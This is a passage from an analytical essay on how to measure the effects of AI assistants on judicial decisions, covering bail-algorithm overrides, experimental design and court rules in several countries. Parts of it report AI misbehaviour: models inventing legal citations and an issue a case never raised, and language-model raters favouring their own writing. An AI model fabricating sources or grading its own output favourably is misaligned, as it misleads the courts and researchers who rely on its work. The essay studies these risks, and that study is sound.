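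The students were new to this work, while court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases. Experienced staff might catch more of the assistant's mistakes, or might gain less from it because they already know where to look. All the students also had a checklist, which isn't standard in the court, and more than twice the usual four minutes. With less time, staff might accept wrong recommendations more often. A single session also can't show whether people stop checking after months of mostly correct advice. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court that could answer these questions.

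Citations are nearly as reliable a measure, and researchers can use them for many more kinds of ruling. A lawyer can take a random sample of citations from signed rulings before and after a court adopts a tool, and check whether each source exists and supports the point it is cited for. Bad citations show that a judge or her staff failed to check the sources, but the outcome may still be right. In the dispute over the dog Kyra, the appeals court upheld an order that cited two invented cases.

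### Bail decisions and later events

A bail decision depends partly on a prediction, so later events can help show whether it was right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges predict better than a risk score when they override it. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received scores and a recommendation. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

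A strict judge may see little misconduct simply because she releases only the safest defendants. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores.

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. At a release rate of just over 80%, the estimated misconduct rate under the algorithm was 13.8%. If a judge released the same share of defendants and 16% of those released committed misconduct, her overrides raised the rate by 2.2 percentage points.

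Selective labels make the algorithm's rate impossible to observe directly, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained. But the city assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so the researchers could plot misconduct against release rates across judges and extend the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

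The comparison with random release is the less certain of the two. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Among the 83% of defendants whom judges did release, the rate was 15.9%, which implies a rate of only about 9% for the detained 17%. The margin of error on that 9% is roughly 12 points, so the detained group may have been riskier than the released group. The margin on the 69% is about 28 points. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain. The researchers also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for the remaining defendants. The assumption that most favours the judges is that all of those defendants would have committed misconduct, and even then at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

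Judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as other judges did, so a court can't use the override rate to measure the quality of decisions. The first group seem to have made better use of information that the score lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Agreement with a tool isn't a good measure either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges were more likely to follow advice to detain when an election was approaching, but misconduct rates barely changed.

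The study shows that most judges would probably have made better predictions if they had followed the score more closely. It can't show whether they would have done worse without the score, because all the judges in the city had it.

A bail decision involves more than predicting misconduct. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but also to release most defendants, so someone still had to decide how much risk to accept. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that data can't settle whether a 20% or a 45% risk should count as high. Detained people can also lose their jobs before any court has convicted them. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would recover about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits. But total misconduct would rise from about 13.2 cases per 100 defendants (0.83 × 15.9) to about 14.7, even though the rate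 among released people would fall. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate doesn't show how much risk to accept. In sentencing, judges can also consider aims such as punishment and deterrence, so better predictions wouldn't necessarily mean better sentences.

### What a reversal rate can hide

The reversal rate can be a very misleading measure of whether decisions became better or worse. A researcher might use it because no later event shows who was right in most rulings, and a higher court has at least examined the decision. The invented figures below illustrate the problem for a higher court that reverses every wrong ruling it sees and no correct ones.

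| Per 1,000 rulings | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings | 100 | 150 |
| Wrong rulings that the losing party appeals | 40 | 30 |
| Correct rulings that the losing party appeals | 160 | 120 |
| Reversal rate | 20% (40 of 200) | 20% (30 of 150) |
| Wrong rulings that stand | 60 | 120 |

The reversal rate among appealed rulings can stay the same even when errors rise by half and the number of wrong rulings that stand doubles. This might happen if losing parties appeal less often because the rulings are longer and better written, and their lawyers see less chance of winning. The number of reversals would also be misleading, because in this example it falls from 40 to 30, which makes the court seem to have improved.

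AI can also distort the reversal rate in other ways. If chatbots help people without lawyers file hundreds of weak appeals, the rate will fall even if trial judges decide exactly as before. Appeals judges may also use AI. If a trial judge's summary left out the supervisor's "fresh blood" remark and the appeals judge relies on a summary from the same tool, neither judge may see it. A better tool might help the appeals court find errors it used to miss, which would make the trial court appear to be getting worse.

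Appeals are especially uninformative about cases like the Los Angeles default judgments. Worledge and colleagues report that only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases there respond to the lawsuit, so very few are likely to appeal. The court could wrongly grant a thousand judgments a year without any visible change in its reversal rate.

The remedy is to have experts review a random sample of rulings that nobody appealed. In the example, 7.5% of unappealed rulings were wrong before the tool was introduced (60 of 800) and 14.1% afterwards (120 of 850). Reviewing about 340 rulings from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the experts always recognised a wrong ruling.

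### Blind review by experts

Experts don't always recognise a wrong ruling, and knowing that a judge used AI may bias them. The researcher can reduce this bias by hiding which judge had the assistant. Pairs of judges decide the same closed cases, and one judge in each pair, chosen at random, gets the assistant. The researcher puts both rulings in the same format, removes names and dates, and has an editor replace phrases typical of AI without changing the reasons. Several experts then compare the two rulings in random order. Afterwards, they guess which judge had the assistant, and the blinding has failed if they are right much more than half the time.

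The experts also need the case file and enough time to read it. In Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, three language models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam includes writing a judgment. GPT-4.1's judgment looked so professional that it initially impressed even the examiners, but they then found that GPT-4.1 had invented an issue the case didn't raise. They gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet and 8 to a smaller Polish model, with 50 needed to pass.

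The examiners knew that AI had written these judgments, because confidentiality rules made a blind comparison impossible. They said this hadn't influenced them, since the work was so much worse than the human candidates'. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own bias. Respondents in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), by contrast, rated chatbots' judgments in an invented consumer case above human ones on key criteria. The models, tasks and raters all differed, so it's unclear which differences explain the disagreement.

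A study should therefore report how often its experts agree. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which compares AI-written research reports, is a useful model from outside law. Five people judged each of 10 pairs, with the source hidden and the order randomised. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Even such low agreement can be useful. Suppose that one ruling in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

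*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.58, which gives *q* = 0.7.

If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority of five would be right 84% of the time, but only if the experts make their mistakes independently. If all five are impressed by the same elegant style, adding more experts won't help.

### Language models as raters

Paying five lawyers to read hundreds of files is expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the three Polish judgments, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model awarded the judgments 88, 90 and 85 points. The examiners had given all three zero points for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28.

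GPT-4o is an older model, and newer ones may mark more strictly. The test can't show whether GPT-4o favours machine-written prose or marks everything leniently, because it didn't mark any judgments written by human candidates. General leniency would matter less, since it would equally raise the scores of rulings written with and without AI.

Favouritism would bias the comparison, and there is good evidence that models favour their own writing over other models' writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a computer could check, such as whether a text contains commas. When a text failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. The bias was strongest when models compared two texts directly, the format that suits human experts best. Using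 a panel of models from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

These tests didn't include human writing, so they don't prove that a model would prefer a ruling drafted with AI to one written by a judge, but the risk is serious enough to test for. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites research linking the bias to a model's ability to recognise its own text, and a model may still recognise that text after edits that hide its origin from a lawyer. In the Pakistani trial, the model that rated the opinions came from the same company as the models behind JudgeGPT, so this bias may have inflated the scores of judges who used the tool.

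Some results are more favourable to AI raters. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model's ratings with those of four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.77, and agreement on a question with fixed categories had a kappa of 0.452. The paper calls this kappa substantial, but it is only moderate on the scale that Worledge and colleagues use. High correlations can't rule out favouritism towards AI-assisted rulings. A model that added 20 points to every AI-assisted ruling could still rank the rulings within the assisted and unassisted groups exactly as the experts do.

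To measure favouritism, the researcher can have experts and the model score the same sample of rulings, some made with AI and some without:

favouritism = (model's score − experts' score, with AI) − (model's score − experts' score, without AI).

If rulings made with AI get an average score of 80 from the model and 60 from the experts, and other rulings get 70 and 65, the model overrates the first group by 20 points and the second by 5, a bias of 15 points towards AI. The researcher could subtract 15 from the model's scores for the remaining rulings made with AI, but with a bias that large, using only the experts' scores would be safer.

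Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model raters all had approval rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher than the stricter of the doctors who rated the same answers.

### Consistency or shared error

Judges who use the same assistant may also begin to decide alike. This would be fairer if similar defendants used to receive very different sentences depending on the judge. But the judges might all be making the same mistake. In the Polish exam, all three models, each from a different developer, got the composition of the panel wrong.

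To tell fairness from shared error, the researcher needs cases with known answers, including some that the tool gets wrong. The debt cases are suitable because the law sets a four-year time limit. She gives the same files to a few dozen judges and randomly chooses which of them can use the tool. The results might look like this.

| | Judges who reach the right answer | Chance that two judges agree |
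|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 70% | 58% |
| With the tool, where it is right | 95% | 91% |
| With the tool, where it is wrong | 20% | 68% |

Agreement rises in both rows with the tool, but accuracy rises only in the row where the tool is right. A court that measured only agreement would mistake the last row for an improvement.

When the law has no single right answer, the researcher can change one fact in the file, such as the severity of distress, and compare the awards. Suppose judges without a tool award $30,000 on average for mild distress and $70,000 for severe distress, and individual awards typically differ from these averages by $20,000. If the tool reduces that spread to $8,000 and the averages stay $40,000 apart, judges are treating similar cases more consistently while still distinguishing mild from severe distress. If the averages move to $45,000 and $55,000, the tool is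 probably leading judges to give too little weight to severity.

An evaluator should also test whether decisions change when facts that shouldn't matter are changed. Worledge and colleagues replaced debtors' names with names that suggested a different race or gender, and found that the assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. They tested only the assistant's recommendations, so a court would need to repeat the test with the people who use the assistant.

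## Designing a study for one court system

Suppose a civil court with 200 judges is about to introduce an AI assistant that searches, summarises and drafts. Each judge decides about ten contested claims a month, and claimants win half of them. The court can train only 100 judges in the first year, so it can choose them by lot without making anyone wait longer than necessary. The other 100 judges are the comparison group until they are trained.

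### The year before launch

The research team needs a year of records from before the launch, showing each judge's share of claims granted, time to judgment and the key documents opened. It should also list any AI that the court already uses. For example, InternetUA reports that three US federal appeals courts use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against procedural rules, and that one of them also uses it to turn handwritten appeals into readable text. Such tools would apply to both groups of judges, so they wouldn't bias the comparison, but the study couldn't measure their effect.

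The system log should start in the same year. Every judge and clerk, including those waiting for the new tool, should also get a short monthly question about public chatbots.

About three months before launch, and before the lottery, all 200 judges take part in a vignette experiment. If the effect is about as large as in earlier anchoring research, 200 judges are enough for only two groups, so the team has to choose one question. A good one is whether judges become more attached to their first view when a language model writes the reasons for it. In the Chinese court studied in *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024), the judge decides first, a model writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them. Many judges regard this order as the safe one, but Liu and Li argue that it may reinforce a judge's first view, including any mistakes in it. Their experiment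 with real judges gave mixed evidence.

The team could ask every judge to record a provisional decision, then give a random half of them an AI draft that supports it. All the judges would then see a further document that supports the opposite decision. If 30% of judges without a draft change their minds but only 14% of those with one do, the draft has made a first decision harder to correct. With 100 judges in each group, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is about 16 percentage points.

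If the experiment comes before the lottery, both groups of judges learn the same lesson from it. The experiment may still make all the judges more careful than they would have been, and so reduce the tool's later influence.

The court should next run the omission audit on 40 closed files, using the exact version of the tool that judges will get. It should decide beforehand what omission rate would make it postpone the launch, because almost any rate may start to look acceptable once it has paid for the training and announced a date.

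### How many judges the study needs

The court decides that a change of 5 percentage points in the share of claims granted would matter. It handles 24,000 contested claims a year, so at least 1,200 would end differently. Suppose that claimants win 50% of claims without the tool and 55% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

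(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² cases.

This comes to 1,560, and slightly different versions of the formula give a few more, so 1,570 is a safe figure.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but cases decided by the same judge resemble each other. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between judges. When claimants win half the time, a ρ of 0.05 means that judges' own grant rates typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points. If each judge contributes *m* cases, the study needs more cases by a factor of

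1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 50 cases per judge, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each group then needs 1,570 × 3.45 cases, or about 5,420, which requires 109 judges.

| Cases per judge | Cases needed per group | Judges needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,420 | 109 |
| 120 | 10,910 | 91 |
| 200 | 17,190 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 79,990 | 80 |

The court has only 100 judges per group, so 50 cases each are too few. A full year gives 120 cases per judge and is just enough. Waiting longer helps very little, because the number of judges needed is

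1,570 × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *m*].

As *m* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays at 0.05, so the number of judges can't fall below 1,570 × 0.05, or about 79. More cases from the same judge show more precisely how that judge rules, but they don't show how other judges would rule.

The team should estimate ρ from the baseline year, because the minimum number of judges per group depends heavily on it. If ρ is 0.02, the minimum falls to 32. If ρ is 0.10, the minimum is 157, and this court can't run the study in this form.

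Baseline records can help more than extra cases. If judges who granted more often last year also tend to do so this year, the team can subtract much of the difference between judges. The number of judges needed is then multiplied by about 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between judges' grant rates in the two years. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number from 91 to 59. The minimum of 79 applies only to a comparison that ignores the judges' earlier rulings.

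All these figures hold only if every judge who gets the tool in the lottery uses it and no other judge does. If 60% of the judges with accounts use AI and 10% of the waiting judges do, a 5-point effect of using it shrinks to a 2.5-point difference between the groups. Detecting that difference takes four times as many cases, and the minimum rises to 314 judges per group. The court would be too small even with baseline records.

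### Drawing lots for judges and for drafts

To make the lottery fair, the team can pair judges who work in the same building and had similar grant rates in the baseline year, then draw one judge from each pair. Mehmood and colleagues describe a more elaborate version in their April 2024 registry update. Their trial in Pakistan sorted judges into 36 blocks by province, age and either repeated survey participation or date of registration. They then made 57 comparisons across three groups of judges and 19 characteristics. Four showed differences that would be significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. The team therefore need not redraw a lottery because of an isolated difference of this kind.

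According to the same document, the researchers put JudgeGPT behind a password so that judges without access couldn't borrow it. The restriction made the tool more attractive, which brought late requests from the 205 newcomers and led to the April draw. The invented court can avoid this by including all 200 judges in its lottery from the start, whether or not they want the tool, and refusing requests to switch groups.

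A second lottery, within the group that has the tool, solves much of the problem of having too few judges. For each claim, the system randomly releases the AI draft either with the file or only after the judge has recorded a provisional decision. Every judge decides both kinds of claim, so differences between judges largely cancel out. The 100 judges decide 12,000 claims in the year, 6,000 of each kind, which is enough to detect a change of about 2.5 points. The comparison also directly tests whether seeing the draft early moves judges' decisions towards it.

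The second lottery has two drawbacks. Judges who record provisional decisions in half their cases may start to form them in the other half too, which would make the measured effect too small. The comparison with the waiting judges would also measure the effect of a tool that releases half its drafts late, which is probably safer than the version a vendor would sell.

### What to fix in advance

Before the launch, the team should publish its plan in a dated public registry. The plan needs one main outcome, taken from the court's register, such as the share of contested claims in which the claimant wins anything. If the team tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the tool affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The plan should also explain how to treat claims that settle, because a tool that speeds up rulings may change which claims settle.

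The sample size calculation has to be for the main outcome. Mehmood and colleagues based theirs on whether judges attended at least one lecture, which has little to do with whether the trial could detect a change in rulings. They also write that about 1,000 judges would let them detect effects as small as 0.7 standard deviations. Two groups of 490 should be able to detect effects of about 0.18 standard deviations, so the 0.7 is probably a mistake.

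The plan should also define hard cases, for example as the quarter of claims with the most pages of evidence at filing. Each judge would decide about 30 hard cases a year, and the study could detect a change of about 5.7 points in those cases. If the team chose the subgroup after seeing the results, it could try page counts, claim values and types of dispute until one showed an effect.

The court should also write down what it will do in response to each possible result. Few courts seem to have done this. *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters article published by LAist, covers pilots of the AI tool Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside County. Los Angeles evaluates the tool every quarter, but officials would not detail the criteria for extending it to criminal and family cases. Riverside's chief executive said there were "no set criteria" for expansion because the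 court was still finding out whether the tool helped staff. Having no set criteria is reasonable for a first trial of the software, but it lets the court call almost any result a success.

### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant result means that chance could easily have produced the observed difference. The tool may still have had an effect, because a small or noisy study will usually miss a real one.

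The team needs an *equivalence test* to conclude that a tool has no important effect. They set a range of effects too small to matter, here −5 to +5 percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With 100 judges per group and 120 claims each, the margin of error is about 3.3 points. The table also includes a small pilot with six judges per group, where the margin is over 15 points.

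| Judges per group | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 points | 2.7 to 9.3 | The tool changed outcomes, though perhaps by less than 5 points |
| 100 | 3 points | −0.3 to 6.3 | Inconclusive: the effect could be zero or important |
| 100 | 1 point | −2.3 to 4.3 | No important effect on the share of claims granted |
| 6 | 1 point | −14.5 to 16.5 | Inconclusive |

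The last three results are all non-significant, but only one is reassuring. The small pilot found the same 1-point change as the large study, but its result is also compatible with the tool changing the outcome of one claim in ten.

Showing that an effect is absent can require a larger study than detecting one. If the tool had no effect, the study with 100 judges per group would have only a 67% chance of showing that. Adjusting for the baseline year, with a correlation of 0.6, would raise the chance to about 91%.

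The range of acceptable change is a legal and political choice, not a statistical one. A court may tolerate a 5-point change in small debt claims but not in evictions. Before the study, it should ask lawyers for both sides what range they would accept, since a vendor would prefer a wide one.

Even a convincing result of this kind shows only the average effect. As in Dane County, a tool could lead claimants to win some claims they would otherwise have lost and lose an equal number they would otherwise have won. To detect this, the team can have the tool draft a ruling in every claim in both groups after the judge has decided, using the same request each time. If decisions match the drafts' outcomes in 78% of claims for judges with the tool and 70% for waiting judges, the tool has influenced decisions, even if claimants win equally often in both groups.

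### When the vendor changes the model

The tool will probably change during a year-long study. Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to LAist, so a change by any of them could alter what judges see. If the tool improves in June, an average for the whole year won't describe the effect of either version.

The simplest protection is a contract that freezes the tool's version for the length of the study, except for urgent security repairs, but the results will then describe a tool that is a year old. A court that expects to keep updating the tool may prefer to study it with updates, as judges would use it, as long as the court can tell when each update happens.

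To check whether updates change the tool's advice, the team keeps 100 fixed requests about closed cases and runs them regularly. It first runs them twice on the same version, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If the proposed outcome differs in 6 of the 100 cases between those two runs, but in 19 between runs before and after an update, the update has changed the tool's advice and the team should repeat the omission audit.

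The court can also randomise the update by using the old version in a random half of claims and the new version in the rest for two months. With 2,000 claims, this would detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in the share of claims granted. The vendor has to keep both versions running, so the court needs to put this in the contract before signing.

Brazil's rules provide some of the information a researcher needs. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees most of the country's courts. Its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) requires electronic case systems to display which AI models they use, with version numbers and the date the list was last updated. Courts must review this list at least once a year and whenever a model changes significantly. A study would also have to store the version number with each output to show which model's output a judge saw on a given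 day.

### Reviewing outcomes and coding judgments by machine

At the end of the year, the team compares the main outcome in the two groups, and experts review a random sample of rulings without knowing which judges had the tool. The waiting judges then get their accounts. The team should keep following appeals from the first year's rulings for another two years.

The court's register shows who won, but not why. Reading the reasons in 24,000 rulings would take lawyers years, so the team may want to use a language model to code them. *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (2026) describes a database for which a language model coded the 440,000 opinions that the US federal courts of appeals published between 1892 and 2025. The model's coding matched human coding 85–90% of the time on key variables, and 80% of the time on whether a decision was liberal or conservative.

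Such error rates can hide much of a tool's effect. Suppose the model codes each ruling correctly with probability *a*, whichever side won and whichever group the judge was in. The measured difference is then

true difference × (2*a* − 1).

If the study identifies who won with 90% accuracy, a true change of 5 percentage points appears as 4, and at 80% accuracy it appears as only 3. If cases are independent, the study would need about 1.6 times as many cases at 90% accuracy as at perfect accuracy, and 2.8 times as many at 80%. The court's register is therefore a much better source for who won.

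The formula also fails if the model makes different mistakes in the two groups. Rulings drafted with AI may state their reasons in a more standard form, which might be easier for the model to code. The model would then count more reasons in those rulings, even if the judges had considered the same number. To check for this, lawyers should code a random sample from each group by hand.

A database of published opinions can show long-term trends, such as whether the reasons a court gives were already changing before AI assistance was introduced. It leaves out rulings that the court chose not to publish. Trial court rulings may also be harder or easier to code than appeals, so a court should measure coding error rates on its own judgments rather than rely on rates from elsewhere.

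### Legal limits and publication

Some countries restrict the study of judges. In France, Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them or help litigants choose a favourable court.

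Those dangers are real, but the same data can reveal injustice. Researchers had to compare individual judges to find the extreme differences between American asylum judges. A ban that protects judges from unfair attacks also protects a court from scrutiny when its results depend mainly on who hears the case.

A French court that wanted to study an AI tool would need legal advice before it linked rulings to judges, even if it replaced their names with codes. The lottery for drafts may avoid this problem, because the analyst needs to know only when the system released the draft in each case and which side won. The court can therefore remove the judges' identities altogether before the analysis.

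Brazil's resolution forbids courts to rely, in the reasons for a decision, on tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict offending, so a trial like Dane County's would probably be illegal there. It also calls for purchased language models to let users delete their requests or choose not to store them. This protects judges' deliberations, but it may prevent a researcher who knows that AI helped with a ruling from seeing what it contributed.

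In the invented court, the team should publish its results by group rather than by judge and list every departure from the plan. Before the launch, the court should commit to publishing on a set date, whatever the results. That date should fall before the court has to renew the vendor's contract. A team whose funding depends on that renewal shouldn't be the only one with access to the data.

### What six court systems would allow

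England and Wales could probably organise a national lottery for access to an AI tool most easily. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) promises "robust testing" of AI tools, and Legal Cheek quotes a passage that makes one steering group the "sole route" for overseeing their development, piloting and deployment. That group could decide to introduce the next tool in random order rather than by seniority. The Judicial Office bought 300 licences for Microsoft's Copilot 365 for leadership judges in July 2025, according to *Courts* (Sackman, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. These judges hold senior posts, so comparing them with their colleagues would mostly measure seniority.

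No single body directs adoption in the American federal courts in this way. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) attribute this fragmented approach partly to decentralised governance. Wu reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have contracts to supply AI tools to the federal judiciary, but that courts and judges have often decided individually whether to adopt AI. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which judges may use locally approved tools. A district could therefore run its own trial, but even the largest has far fewer than 200 judges, so several districts would have to join to reach that number.

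In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys are testing the AI tool Learned Hand. That is too few judges to assign the tool by lottery, but the court could randomise the timing of drafts. To detect a 5-point change, the study would need about 520 motions from each judge, or ten a week for a year, and the result would apply only to those six. It is unclear whether the pilot can affect rulings at all. The court's executive officer told CalMatters that the judges use the tool for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings, but a spokesperson said that the court tests it on motions that judges have already decided. Such tests can measure the tool's accuracy but not its effect on rulings. The contract also allows the court to use the tool on live cases.

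Judges in Shenzhen's court handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, according to court figures in Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The court reports no comparison group, so the increase may have come from longer hours or simpler cases, and the figures don't show who won. The AI system's planned expansion to dozens of other Chinese cities is a better opportunity for a study. If a lottery set the order, researchers could fairly compare the early cities with those still waiting. The court's research partner might not be independent, because it also works with the court on developing the technology, according to the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*.

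Brazil has the most useful rules on records. When generative AI helps to draft a ruling, the judge may choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must record it automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Courts must also report to a national register, Sinapses, when a tool goes into use, so researchers can get the launch dates they need to compare courts. Tamer (2025) notes in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro* that the resolution covers all courts except the Supreme Federal Court. Some courts may not keep these records properly, so a researcher should first ask for a month of them. Judges may also take out private subscriptions if their court offers no suitable tool, and then the record depends partly on what they report.

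Rules on assigning cases need the same caution. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure requires random distribution, but related cases usually go to the same judge. Nukta reports that Pakistan's Supreme Court has praised China and Brazil, among others, for using AI to assign cases randomly or to filter filings by complexity. Random assignment makes judges' caseloads comparable, but filtering by complexity may send hard cases to particular judges. Where the rule is uncertain, the researcher should compare the judges' caseloads before relying on it.

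| Court system | Tool and who controls it | Random assignment of cases | Judgments and logs | Strongest feasible design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | AI research tools under contract; courts and judges largely decide on use | Usual, under each court's own rules | Dockets and most rulings are public; no public national log of AI use | Lottery for accounts across several districts |
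| Los Angeles | Learned Hand, under a contract with the court | Uncertain; check the docket | Court files are mostly public; logs are not | Random timing of drafts, motion by motion |
| England and Wales | Copilot 365 for leadership judges, and pilots under one steering group | No; listing staff allocate cases under judges' direction | Many higher-court judgments are online, but few from lower courts; logs are internal | National rollout in random order |
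| Pakistan | JudgeGPT, built by researchers with the Federal Judicial Academy | Uncertain; check the docket | Researchers had the chat logs, but output figures only by district | New lottery that records outcomes for each judge |
| Shenzhen | The court's own system, covering nearly all civil and commercial cases | The general rule in China, with exceptions | Public databases of judgments are incomplete; logs are internal | Random order of adoption in the next cities |
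| Brazil | Courts build or buy tools under CNJ rules | Required by law, with exceptions | Most judgments are public; courts must log AI drafting internally | Staged lottery within a large court, using its automatic records |
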